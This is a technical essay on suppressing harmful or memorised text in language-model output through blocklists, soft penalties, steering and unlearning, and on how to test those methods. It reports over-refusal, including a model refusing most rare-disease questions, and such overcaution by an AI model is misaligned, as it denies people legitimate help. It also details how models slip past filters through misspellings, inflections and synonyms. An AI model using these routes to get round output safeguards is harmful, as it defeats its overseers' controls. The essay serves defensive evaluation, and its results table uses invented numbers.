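This is the cleanest test of how much quality falls when the model has no good alternative word. The answer is a single word, so false matches can't occur and changes can't build up over a long text. Scores fell 6 to 9 points when the natural word was unavailable. An ordinary ban might lower scores less, because it would leave the rest of the vocabulary open. The prompt also still included the instruction to answer "Positive" or "Negative", which may have contributed to the drop.

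The same figures are discouraging for an operator who wants to suppress a meaning, because the models still conveyed the right verdict in 76% to 86% of cases without using either word for it.

A soft penalty is the usual remedy when there is no good alternative, provided that an occasional listed word is acceptable.

### How small changes add up

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the KL divergence caused by blocking over a whole text exactly equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts the decoder produces.

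Removing 10% of the probability at one step changes the model's distribution by only 0.105 nats. If the decoder does this 20 times in a reply, the total is 2.1 nats, as much as one step at which it removes 88%. With a soft penalty of λ = 2 on the same tokens, the total would be 1.2 nats. By this measure, a ban list that rarely matches anything has almost no effect, while a strict output format can change the distribution at nearly every token.

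In one example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. Without this constraint, the model would have begun with a sentence, so the decoder had to force unlikely tokens for the opening bracket and field name. The model then answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON with the draft in its context, it gave the correct answer, 14.

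Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Reddy and colleagues think this is because the draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask changes less. But a draft also gives the model room to work out the answer, which a form with one field doesn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of repeated intervention and unfamiliar text from the effect of lacking that room. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write down partial results and can produce a wrong answer in a valid format.

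The mask may reduce quality less than the instruction that accompanies it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, first asking for a format in the prompt and then also enforcing it with a mask. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. When an experiment adds an instruction and a block at the same time, researchers can easily attribute to the block a loss that the instruction caused.

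Averages can hide severe failures, though. Asking GPT-5.4 nano for XML lowered its score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points, but enforcing the format lowered it by 59.4. Lee and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of that model, since its scores barely changed when they enforced JSON.

None of these format studies isolates the effect of unfamiliar text. The experiment by Kamijo and colleagues comes closer. They removed the same number of top tokens at the start of words and in the middle, and accuracy was far lower when the removals were in the middle. The third-ranked token at the start of a word often begins another sensible word, but in the middle it usually produces a misspelling, and the model then has to continue from text unlike most of its training data.

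## How models rephrase around a block

Blocking a token in the middle of a word can cause a misspelling, which makes ordinary text worse and can also defeat the block, because readers usually still understand the word. Models also produce other word forms, synonyms and changes in spacing that the blocklist doesn't cover. Users can provoke this deliberately by how they word a prompt, but it happens even when nobody is trying to get round the list.

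### A filter against copied text

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them word for word, which can reveal private details or infringe copyright. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a hard block called MemFree. MemFree uses a list of the ten-token sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes. Whenever the next token would complete a listed sequence, the decoder removes that token and takes the next most likely one.

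To store such a long list, they used a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software runs seven hash functions on it. Each function turns the sequence into a position in the row, and the software sets the bit there to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the same seven positions and checks whether the bits at those positions are all 1.

A listed sequence always passes this check, so the filter never misses one. An unlisted sequence passes only if other sequences happen to have set all seven of its bits. The memory required depends on how often the operator will accept such a false match:

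bits per sequence = −ln(false match rate) ÷ (ln 2)²

At MemFree's false-positive rate of 1%, the filter uses 9.6 bits per sequence, regardless of the sequence's length. The whole filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences.

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They took 30,000 passages from the Pile, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and had it generate 50 more with greedy decoding. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they weren't on the list.

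### The near-copies that remained

A search for exact copies would therefore rate MemFree as almost perfect. But Ippolito and colleagues also compared the continuations with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and equals 1 when they are identical. With the filter on, BLEU stayed near 0.6 for every size of model. These are some of the changes that let copied text through:

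| Blocked wording | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Wildlife | Wildife |
| at least | at lest |
| the claim | the claims |
| French Quarter | French quarter |
| reckoned with | reckon with |
| three sections | three categories |

Other near-copies differed in punctuation or spacing, or had "&" in place of "and". In one case the decoder blocked the colon in a "mailto:" link. The model wrote "://" instead and then gave a person's full email address.

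Two of the changes in the table come from the same sentence. After writing "claims", the model copied the next nine tokens, "may be used only for food which is at". The word "least" would have completed a listed ten-token sequence, so the decoder blocked it. The model wrote "lest" instead and went on copying. Changing one token in ten is enough to get past the filter, so the model can still copy 90% of a passage.

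Even if the list held three-token sequences, the model could still reproduce two thirds of a passage, and the decoder would also block many everyday phrases. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a later paper on copyright, tests MemFree as a comparison method, with sequences of three to ten tokens.

GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, behaved the same way. Its optional filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues gave it the beginnings of widely copied texts, Copilot continued them with altered capitals, small errors or different spacing. In a standard software licence, for instance, it misspelled "redistribute".

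The GPT-Neo results don't show how often this would happen with sensitive prose, because many of the closest copies were lists of numbers or repetitive code, which a model can easily continue after one altered token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a near-copy can still infringe copyright, and that models can sometimes produce near-copies of works that nobody can extract from them word for word.

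### Banned words in Czech translations

In languages with many word endings, a model can also get past a list of blocked words by changing a word's ending. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) had a model translate 50 English sentences into Czech, banned the content words of each translation, and had the model translate the sentences again. Ideally, the second translation would express the same meaning in new words.

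The study compared two ways of enforcing the ban during decoding. The first, a score penalty, lowers the score of any token that would complete a banned word, but doesn't rule the token out. The second, beam filtering, works on the set of candidate translations that the decoder keeps at each step. It drops any candidate that contains a banned word, unless the model gave that word a log probability above a threshold. With a threshold of −0.2, for example, a candidate stays if the model gave its banned word a probability above about 82%.

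In the table, BLEU measures overlap with up to 1,000 reference translations per sentence, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Setting | Banned words still present | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100% | 46.5 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 89% | 46.6 |
| Penalty of 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| Penalty of 3 | 30% | 26.8 |
| Filter, threshold −1 | 76% | 45.1 |
| Filter, threshold −0.2 | 31% | 33.9 |
| Filter, threshold 0 | 9% | 8.7 |

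The smallest penalty did no damage but removed only about one banned word in nine. With a penalty of 3, nearly a third of the banned words remained and BLEU fell by more than 40%. This is a much harsher test than an ordinary ban list, because it bans almost every important word in the sentence.

Jon and colleagues judged the two methods similar, but the filter scored seven points higher when each method left about 30% of the banned words. That difference could be chance, since there were only 50 sentences.

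A threshold of 0 should remove every banned word, yet 9% remained. Some probably remained because they split into tokens in unusual ways. In one translation from another part of the study, a quotation mark before a banned word changed how the word split into tokens, and the word appeared unchanged in the output.

They also counted how often a banned word returned in a different form. They did this with a third method, a model trained to accept a list of banned words along with the sentence, so the figures may not hold for the penalty or the filter. Of the banned words, 9% appeared in exactly the banned form, and 34% appeared either in that form or with a different ending.

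Eight words were banned in one sentence about the rapper Mac Miller. The model still used four of them in another inflection, such as "text" for "texty", and a fifth in an alternative spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi".

### Why this happens without intent

Ippolito and colleagues write figuratively that models "cheat" the filter. The filter's list is in the decoding software, and the model has no information about it except the unusual tokens that end up in its prefix.

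The prefix makes a particular meaning likely, so words similar to the blocked one in meaning or spelling often have high logits too. These are the unlisted equivalents that keep harm at a single step from falling below S ÷ (S + H). The word that replaces the blocked one becomes part of the prefix. If it is a synonym or a misspelling, the prefix means almost the same as it would have with the blocked word, so the model tends to continue in the same direction.

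Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how strongly a prefix can make a model favour a particular word. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a clear one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used it anyway in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. A decoder block would have kept the word out every time. But it acts after the model's last layer, so it can't reduce the model's tendency to give the same answer in other words.

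The experiment by Kamijo and colleagues suggests that a model's second choice of word is often good enough. In one condition, they blocked the most likely token at the start of nearly every word while models solved school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-32B still solved 90% and 93% of the problems they had solved without the block, though their replies became about 1.4 times as long. The blocking method could miss numerals, so the models may have been free to use the numbers they needed.

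Smaller or less trained models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 16% of its correct answers, and the version of Gemma-3-12B without instruction tuning kept 25%. If harmful text follows the same pattern, blocking a list of words will remove less of the harmful meaning from a stronger model's output.

When the task was to write Python code, almost every program failed, because Python has no synonym for a keyword like "return". A block therefore suppresses meaning best where there is only one way to express it, whereas in ordinary prose there are usually several.

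Greedy decoding makes rewording more reliable than sampling does, because it always takes the most likely replacement. If a misspelling had 60% of the remaining probability at each of five blocked tokens, sampling would choose it all five times in only about 8% of passages (0.6⁵). The GPT-Neo tests used greedy decoding, so sampling might have produced fewer near-copies.

### Longer lists and word stems

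Rewording can still get past a longer blocklist, which is the simplest response to it. MemFree's list had room for about 1.3 billion sequences, and near-copies still got through. A list drawn from existing text will also lack most misspellings, because a word can be misspelled in so many ways.

Long lists also block more harmless text. Ippolito and colleagues checked how many reference answers on standard tests a model could not write with the filter on. The filter would block at least one sequence in 89% of summaries of US bills. The blocked sequences include the titles of laws, such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. They suggest excluding sources that a model may freely copy, such as legal documents, from the list.

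The figure was 87% for summaries of scientific papers, but false matches account for most of it. The filter matched 1.4% of the ten-token sequences in those summaries, and false matches alone would produce about 1%. Cutting the false match rate to 0.1% would take only 50% more memory, according to the storage formula.

Blocking word stems is a better way to stop a model from evading a block by changing a word's ending, provided that the decoder enforces it. In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, 12% of Gemma's unrestricted descriptions contained a related form of a forbidden word but not the word itself. When the decoder blocked the stems, none did.

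Jon and colleagues tried to do the same through training, by giving their translation model lists of stems instead of full words. The share of banned words that returned with a different ending fell from 25% to 17%, which they count as a partial success. But the share that returned unchanged rose from 9% to 22%, so the share that appeared in any form rose from 34% to 39%. BLEU also fell, from 38.5 to 36.9.

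Even a strictly enforced list of stems can't catch a synonym or a foreign word. Among the descriptions that human guessers read in the Taboo experiment, 6% of those from the blocking conditions switched from Italian to another language, while those written under a prompt instruction stayed in Italian.

### GUARD: adding a score for meaning

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, combine a list with a score for meaning. Their aim is unlearning, which means making a model behave as though it had never trained on certain material. GUARD does this during generation, without changing the weights:

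1. A small classifier examines the activations that the prompt produces and predicts whether it asks about the material to forget. If it doesn't, the decoder leaves the reply alone.
2. Otherwise, the software finds the most similar answer in a store of forgotten answers and extracts the key phrases. These become the forbidden list for this reply.
3. The decoder writes with beam search, keeping the seven best candidate texts at each step. It stores the forbidden phrases in a trie and discards any candidate whose latest tokens match one, even if only the first token matches so far.
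4. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, compares the candidate's last word with each forbidden phrase. If the cosine similarity is 0.5 or more, the decoder discards the candidate. Below 0.5, it subtracts a penalty in proportion to the similarity.

GUARD therefore uses a hard block for the forbidden phrases and words close to them in meaning, and a soft penalty for more distant words. It applies Sentence-BERT to only one word at a time, so if "civil engineer" is forbidden, a description such as "he designs bridges" might still get through.

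Deng and colleagues ran their main tests on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. They trained models on the full set, then tried to make them forget 1% of it. They also trained comparison models without that 1%. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the forgetting model and the comparison model prefer right answers to wrong ones. A value of 1 means the test finds no difference, while a value near zero means the models are easy to tell apart. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with overlap measured from 0 to 1.

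| Model | Forget quality | Overlap with the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000004 | 0.99 |
| Never trained on these authors | 1 | 0.41 |
| GUARD | 0.165 | 0.39 |
| GUARD without the trie | 0.054 | 0.42 |
| GUARD without the meaning score | 0.003 | 0.50 |

Removing the meaning score did more damage than removing the trie. That is direct evidence that exact matching alone lets related words through.

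With another model, OPT-2.7B, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered forget quality from 0.40 to 0.10, probably because the decoder missed too many related words. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 left forget quality at 0.40 but reduced the overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.43 to 0.22. A model that had never seen the authors had an overlap of 0.42, so the lower threshold suppressed more than necessary.

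GUARD didn't succeed with larger amounts of material. For Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.00002 when the material to forget was 5% of the set, and below 0.000001 when it was 10%. Part of this drop may come from the statistical test, which detects smaller differences when there are more questions.

The model's general ability didn't change in these tests because the classifier rarely applied the decoder to unrelated questions. The classifier made no errors on the original questions, so the decoder never interfered with replies about other authors. On general-knowledge questions, its false alarm rate was at most 0.6%. The tests therefore show little about how much harmless text the meaning score would block if it ran on every reply. Blocking also depends on the classifier recognising the question, and it missed 2.6% of reworded questions about the forgotten authors.

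### What GUARD writes instead

In the sample replies, the blocked probability moves to other answers. Asked which genre one author writes in, the original model answered "leadership". With GUARD it answered "business", which still hints at the answer it was meant to forget. Asked about another author's father, it changed "a civil engineer" to "unemployed", which is false.

Forget quality doesn't penalise such inventions. It gives higher scores to methods whose results resemble those of a model never trained on the author, and that model also makes up answers. A method that replaced every sensitive answer with "I'm not sure" scored only 0.0002. This hardly matters for fictional authors, but if the question is about a real person, admitting ignorance would usually be better than making a false statement about their family.

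On a collection of BBC news articles, GUARD cut word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 4.3 and factual recall from 63.9 to 4.9. A model that had never trained on those articles scored 20.8 and 33.1, so GUARD again suppressed more than true forgetting would have. It also did badly on a test for traces of the articles in the model's predictions, scoring 109.6 where the ideal is zero. Deng and colleagues list this result as a limitation but also doubt that the test is reliable.

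GUARD would be harder to apply to instructions for making a poison, because it needs a stored answer to take the forbidden phrases from, and dangerous instructions can be written in many ways.

### Doing without a list of phrases

A soft penalty can also target tokens based on a whole protected passage. One of the comparison methods in *Anchored Decoding* computes the logits twice, with and without the passage in the prompt, and lowers the logits of tokens that the passage makes more likely. This method needs no handmade list, but it penalizes a synonym only if the passage makes that synonym more likely too.

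Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, argue that matching tokens against a list may miss paraphrases, and work on the model's activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many separate features, to find the features linked to copyrighted material, then limit those features while the model writes. They report less infringement with no loss of general ability.

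Steering methods can affect wordings that nobody put on a block list, but they can also change the text in unexpected ways. Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to steer Gemma away from the forbidden words in Taboo. Of the resulting descriptions that human guessers read, 45% switched from Italian to another language. The guessers still identified the answer 31% of the time.

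## Testing a suppression method before relying on it

Any blocklist can score well when replies are searched only for its own entries, yet still let the content through in other wording, as MemFree did with near-copies. A better test takes several measurements of the same replies, and much of the work is choosing the prompts and checking the judge.

### Prompts and settings

The test needs three sets of prompts: prompts meant to provoke the harmful text, a sample of ordinary requests, and harmless requests that call for words on the list. The operator should write down the pass marks before running anything, and reserve for the test some prompts that were not used to build the list or choose λ.

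The test should use the same model, temperature and top-p that users will get, because top-p truncation can turn a soft penalty into a ban. The unmodified model should answer the same prompts so that the operator can tell how much of the result comes from the method.

### Strings and meaning

The first measurement is a text search for the listed strings, including partial words like "snai". For the second, a person or a judge model reads each reply and decides whether it conveys the harmful content.

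The judge that scores harm should not use the suppression method's word list, because its score would then drop as soon as the listed words disappeared, even if the replies were still harmful. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) took a similar precaution in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by filtering replies with one toxicity classifier and scoring them with another, Perspective API. Two classifiers trained on similar comments can still make the same mistakes, so people should read some of the replies too.

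A substring search and a judge model can differ widely in how many replies they label unsafe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a substring search labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones that a judge model found. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 185 replies.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

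A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from replies that people have labelled, then correcting the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

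Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If it flags 12% of replies before a block and 6% after it, the corrected rates are 9.3% and 1.3%. The block therefore removed about 86% of the harm, although the raw rate fell by only half.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a block shifts harmful text toward less common wording, which the judge may miss more often. People should therefore label a sample from each version of the model.

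Some judges overcount harm and others undercount it. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering in audio models, the judge flagged 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe and missed only 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe, so the paper treats its harm rates as upper bounds. But a judge like this would still flag about 14% of replies as harmful if a method had removed all the harm.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the judge misses most failures. If a judge catches only a fifth of the failures and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. A measured rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked what the judge misses.

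Judge models also recognise explicit harm such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two judge models from different developers to rate replies from 21 open-weight models. The two sets of ratings matched almost perfectly on refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful answers (0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. An operator who uses two judges can at least have a person review the replies on which they disagree.

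### Inspecting the alternatives

A harm rate doesn't show why a method failed. For that, the operator can look at a sample of the steps where the decoder intervened:

1. Save the prefix and the 20 or so most likely permitted tokens, with their original probabilities.
2. Let the model continue each of those tokens for a few words, because a fragment such as "sna" means little by itself.
3. Have a person mark each continuation as harmful or harmless.
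4. Add up the probabilities of each group to get S and H, and calculate S ÷ (S + H) for each step before averaging.

Suppose the leading alternatives at one step are a synonym of the blocked word with 12% probability, a misspelling of it with 6%, and harmless words with 10% in total. The harmful share of that probability is 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. With greedy decoding, the model would write the synonym. The operator can add the harmful alternatives to the list.

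Steering usually acts at every token, so there are no separate interventions to inspect. The operator can instead run the unsteered model on the same prefixes and inspect the steps where the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions is largest.

### Equal quality, then equal suppression

The operator should first adjust every version of the model until each loses the same amount of quality on ordinary requests, and then compare the harm that remains. The operator should also bring every version to the same harm rate and compare quality. Without these adjustments, the test might compare a mild penalty with a strong steering vector, and the operator would learn little about which method is better. Ratings from people who don't know which version wrote a reply measure quality better than perplexity does.

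Both comparisons are necessary because one method can be better for a modest reduction in harmful text and another for a large one. Ko and colleagues found this when they tested SASA with and without a word block.

A hard block has no strength setting, so the operator can adjust it only by changing its list of tokens. With the same list, a soft penalty usually damages the text less than a block does, so the soft penalty may need a longer list for the two to produce text of equal quality.

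### Rare failures and repeated tries

If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 is 63%. A product that answers a million requests a day would produce about a thousand harmful answers daily.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 answers would still contain no failures about 5% of the time, so a clean run of that size rules out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of answers, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 answers with no failures. If the judge catches only half the failures, the limit doubles.

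These figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts aren't 1,000 independent trials, because they cover only 100 situations. Repeating a prompt instead shows what can happen when one user keeps trying. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply on each try, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 tries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 plainly harmful requests that were not worded to get around the models' training. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

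| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rise could come from false alarms by the judge. With 10,000 answers per request, a false alarm rate of 0.01% would make 63% of requests look harmful. The result for Olmo suggests that the rate was lower than that, at least on its replies.

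Angell and colleagues also tested a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They sampled from a distribution in which harmful answers are more common, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

### leak@k

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests models after unlearning by sampling several replies to the same question. Its metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If each reply is scored yes or no for leaking the answer, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k replies leaks it.

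The researchers generated 200 replies per question and used them to calculate leak@k, the chance that a random selection of k replies includes at least one leak. If 2 of the 200 replies leak, leak@1 is 1%. A selection of 128 leaves out 72 replies, and the chance that both leaks are among those 72 is (72 × 71) ÷ (200 × 199), or 13%, so leak@128 is 87%.

The table shows results on TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

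| Model | One reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on these authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO, a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The second row is the baseline for the others. A model that had never been trained on the authors still "leaked" 62.2% of the time in 128 replies, so lucky guesses or scoring errors must account for a large part of the totals. NPO is about 12 points above that baseline. RULE is far below it, so it suppresses answers that the baseline model would sometimes guess.

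Sampling settings had a large effect on leakage. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more replies, even at a temperature of 1, but with top-p at 1 it grew even at a temperature of 0.2. A method can therefore look safe in a test with greedy decoding and still leak when replies to users are sampled. All the methods in the table change the weights, so the figures can't be used to predict how well a penalty or a block would work, but an operator can calculate leak@k for those too.

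### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to find

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk at a scale too large to test. For each query they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries:

−ln(−ln p) = a × ln n + b

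Here p is the probability for a query so risky that only one in n is worse, and a and b are the fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 query 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 2%.

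When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which may not hold once users start looking for ways around a block. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword because this takes little compute. But if the operator's word list blocks that keyword, its probability is always zero and the forecast is useless. The operator would have to sample replies and judge their meaning, which Jones and colleagues tried on a smaller scale.

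Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that deliberately searching for prompts that break the model finds failures faster but doesn't show how common they are. Such searches are still a good source of new entries for the list.

### Harmless uses of listed words

The third set of prompts tests for excessive suppression. It should include at least these kinds of text:

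- Medical questions. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical models, gives a recipe for safe questions with alarming words, such as "kill bacteria" or a request to define the lethal dose of morphine.
- Legal work, such as a summary of a judgment in a poisoning case.
- News reports about the harm.
- Quotations. Someone who repeats an insult to object to it is mentioning the word, not using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes this confusion as a common cause of false alarms in toxicity classifiers. A token block can't make the distinction either.

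Paech and colleagues' test of requested phrases belongs in this set as well.

The operator should count how many replies are proper answers, how many are refusals and how many are damaged answers. A token block rarely produces a refusal. It is more likely to damage the answer by making the model misspell a drug's name or substitute a different drug, and a count of refusals would include neither.

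Refusals can also distort a score if they count as errors. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions from a medical licensing exam and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none. On the exam, Fable 5 scored 79.7% when refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered.

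On another medical test, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the same model refused only 3 of 610 conversations about mental health. Because results differ between medical tests, one set of medical prompts is not enough to test a suppression method.

What users say about themselves can affect refusals as much as what they ask. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked for the key information. When the prompt also said that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Qwen3 8B refused almost nothing with either prompt. These refusals came from the models' training, but an operator who steers a model towards refusal should check for the same effect, along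 with the other side effects of steering.

More refusals don't guarantee less harm. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, refusal and harm rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

### Dialects and identity terms

Excessive suppression affects some people more than others. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

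*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters for training data with three guard models. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. These rates are high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so only the differences between groups are informative.

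Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so an operator should tell the people who check the judge which dialect a text is likely to be in. *Not Safe for All* (2026) shows that the problem persists in filters for image generators. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English at a rate 28 percentage points higher than those in standard American English, but showed almost no gap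 for Indian English.

Matched pairs are the simplest test. The operator writes the same request with and without an identity term, or in two dialects, and compares how often the model answers properly.

### What detoxification did in 2021

Welbl and colleagues showed early on how these problems combine. They tested three methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic text from the training data, choosing the least toxic of up to four continuations, and steering the activations while the model wrote. Without intervention, 87% of toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts led to at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective classified as toxic. The strongest combinations reduced this to 8%.

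Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore have mainly removed harmless mentions of gay people.

The training filters also worsened the model's predictions more for text about women than for text about men, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

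An average over all text can hide such damage. If a filter always accepts at least a share ε of the model's replies, it can raise the average loss per token by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n, where n is the reply's length in tokens. A filter that rejects 90% of all 100-token replies would raise the loss by no more than 0.023 nats per token, even if every rejected reply was about one group of people.

### A results table

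In this example, which uses invented numbers, an operator wants to keep an assistant from explaining how to make poisons and has a list of 300 strings to suppress. The operator sets the soft penalty and the hard block so that each lowers quality on ordinary requests by two points. The soft penalty needs a longer list, of 1,200 strings, to reach that loss.

| Invented results | No suppression | Soft penalty | Hard block | Steering |
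|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 hostile prompts** | | | | |
| Contains one of the 300 strings | 42% | 6% | 0% | 19% |
| Gives harmful instructions (corrected for judge error) | 40% | 27% | 31% | 14% |
| At least one harmful reply in 25 tries | 78% | 62% | 70% | 41% |
| Harmful share of unlisted alternatives | 68% | 55% | 68% | 30% |
| **Ordinary requests** | | | | |
| Quality, out of 100 | 86 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
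| Quality when adjusted to 27% harm | – | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| **Harmless uses answered properly** | | | | |
| Medical | 97% | 88% | 61% | 79% |
| Legal | 98% | 90% | 64% | 83% |
| News | 98% | 91% | 66% | 85% |
| Quotations | 96% | 85% | 40% | 88% |
| **Loss in matched pairs** | | | | |
| Dialect instead of standard English | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points | 9 points |
| With an identity term | 0 points | 0 points | 1 point | 7 points |

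The hard block passes the string test because it removed every listed string, but 31% of the replies still explain how to make a poison. It eliminated less than a quarter of the harm because, at the steps where the decoder blocked a word, 68% of the remaining probability was on other harmful continuations, as the row on alternatives shows. The block also spoiled more than a third of the medical answers.

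Steering leaves a listed string in 19% of replies, but it leaves less than half as much harm as the block does. It also treats dialect speakers worse, which neither the string search nor the quality score would have shown.

With 1,000 replies per method, chance alone could produce a difference about as large as the one between 27% and 31% harm. The operator would need to test more hostile prompts before preferring the soft penalty to the block because of this difference.
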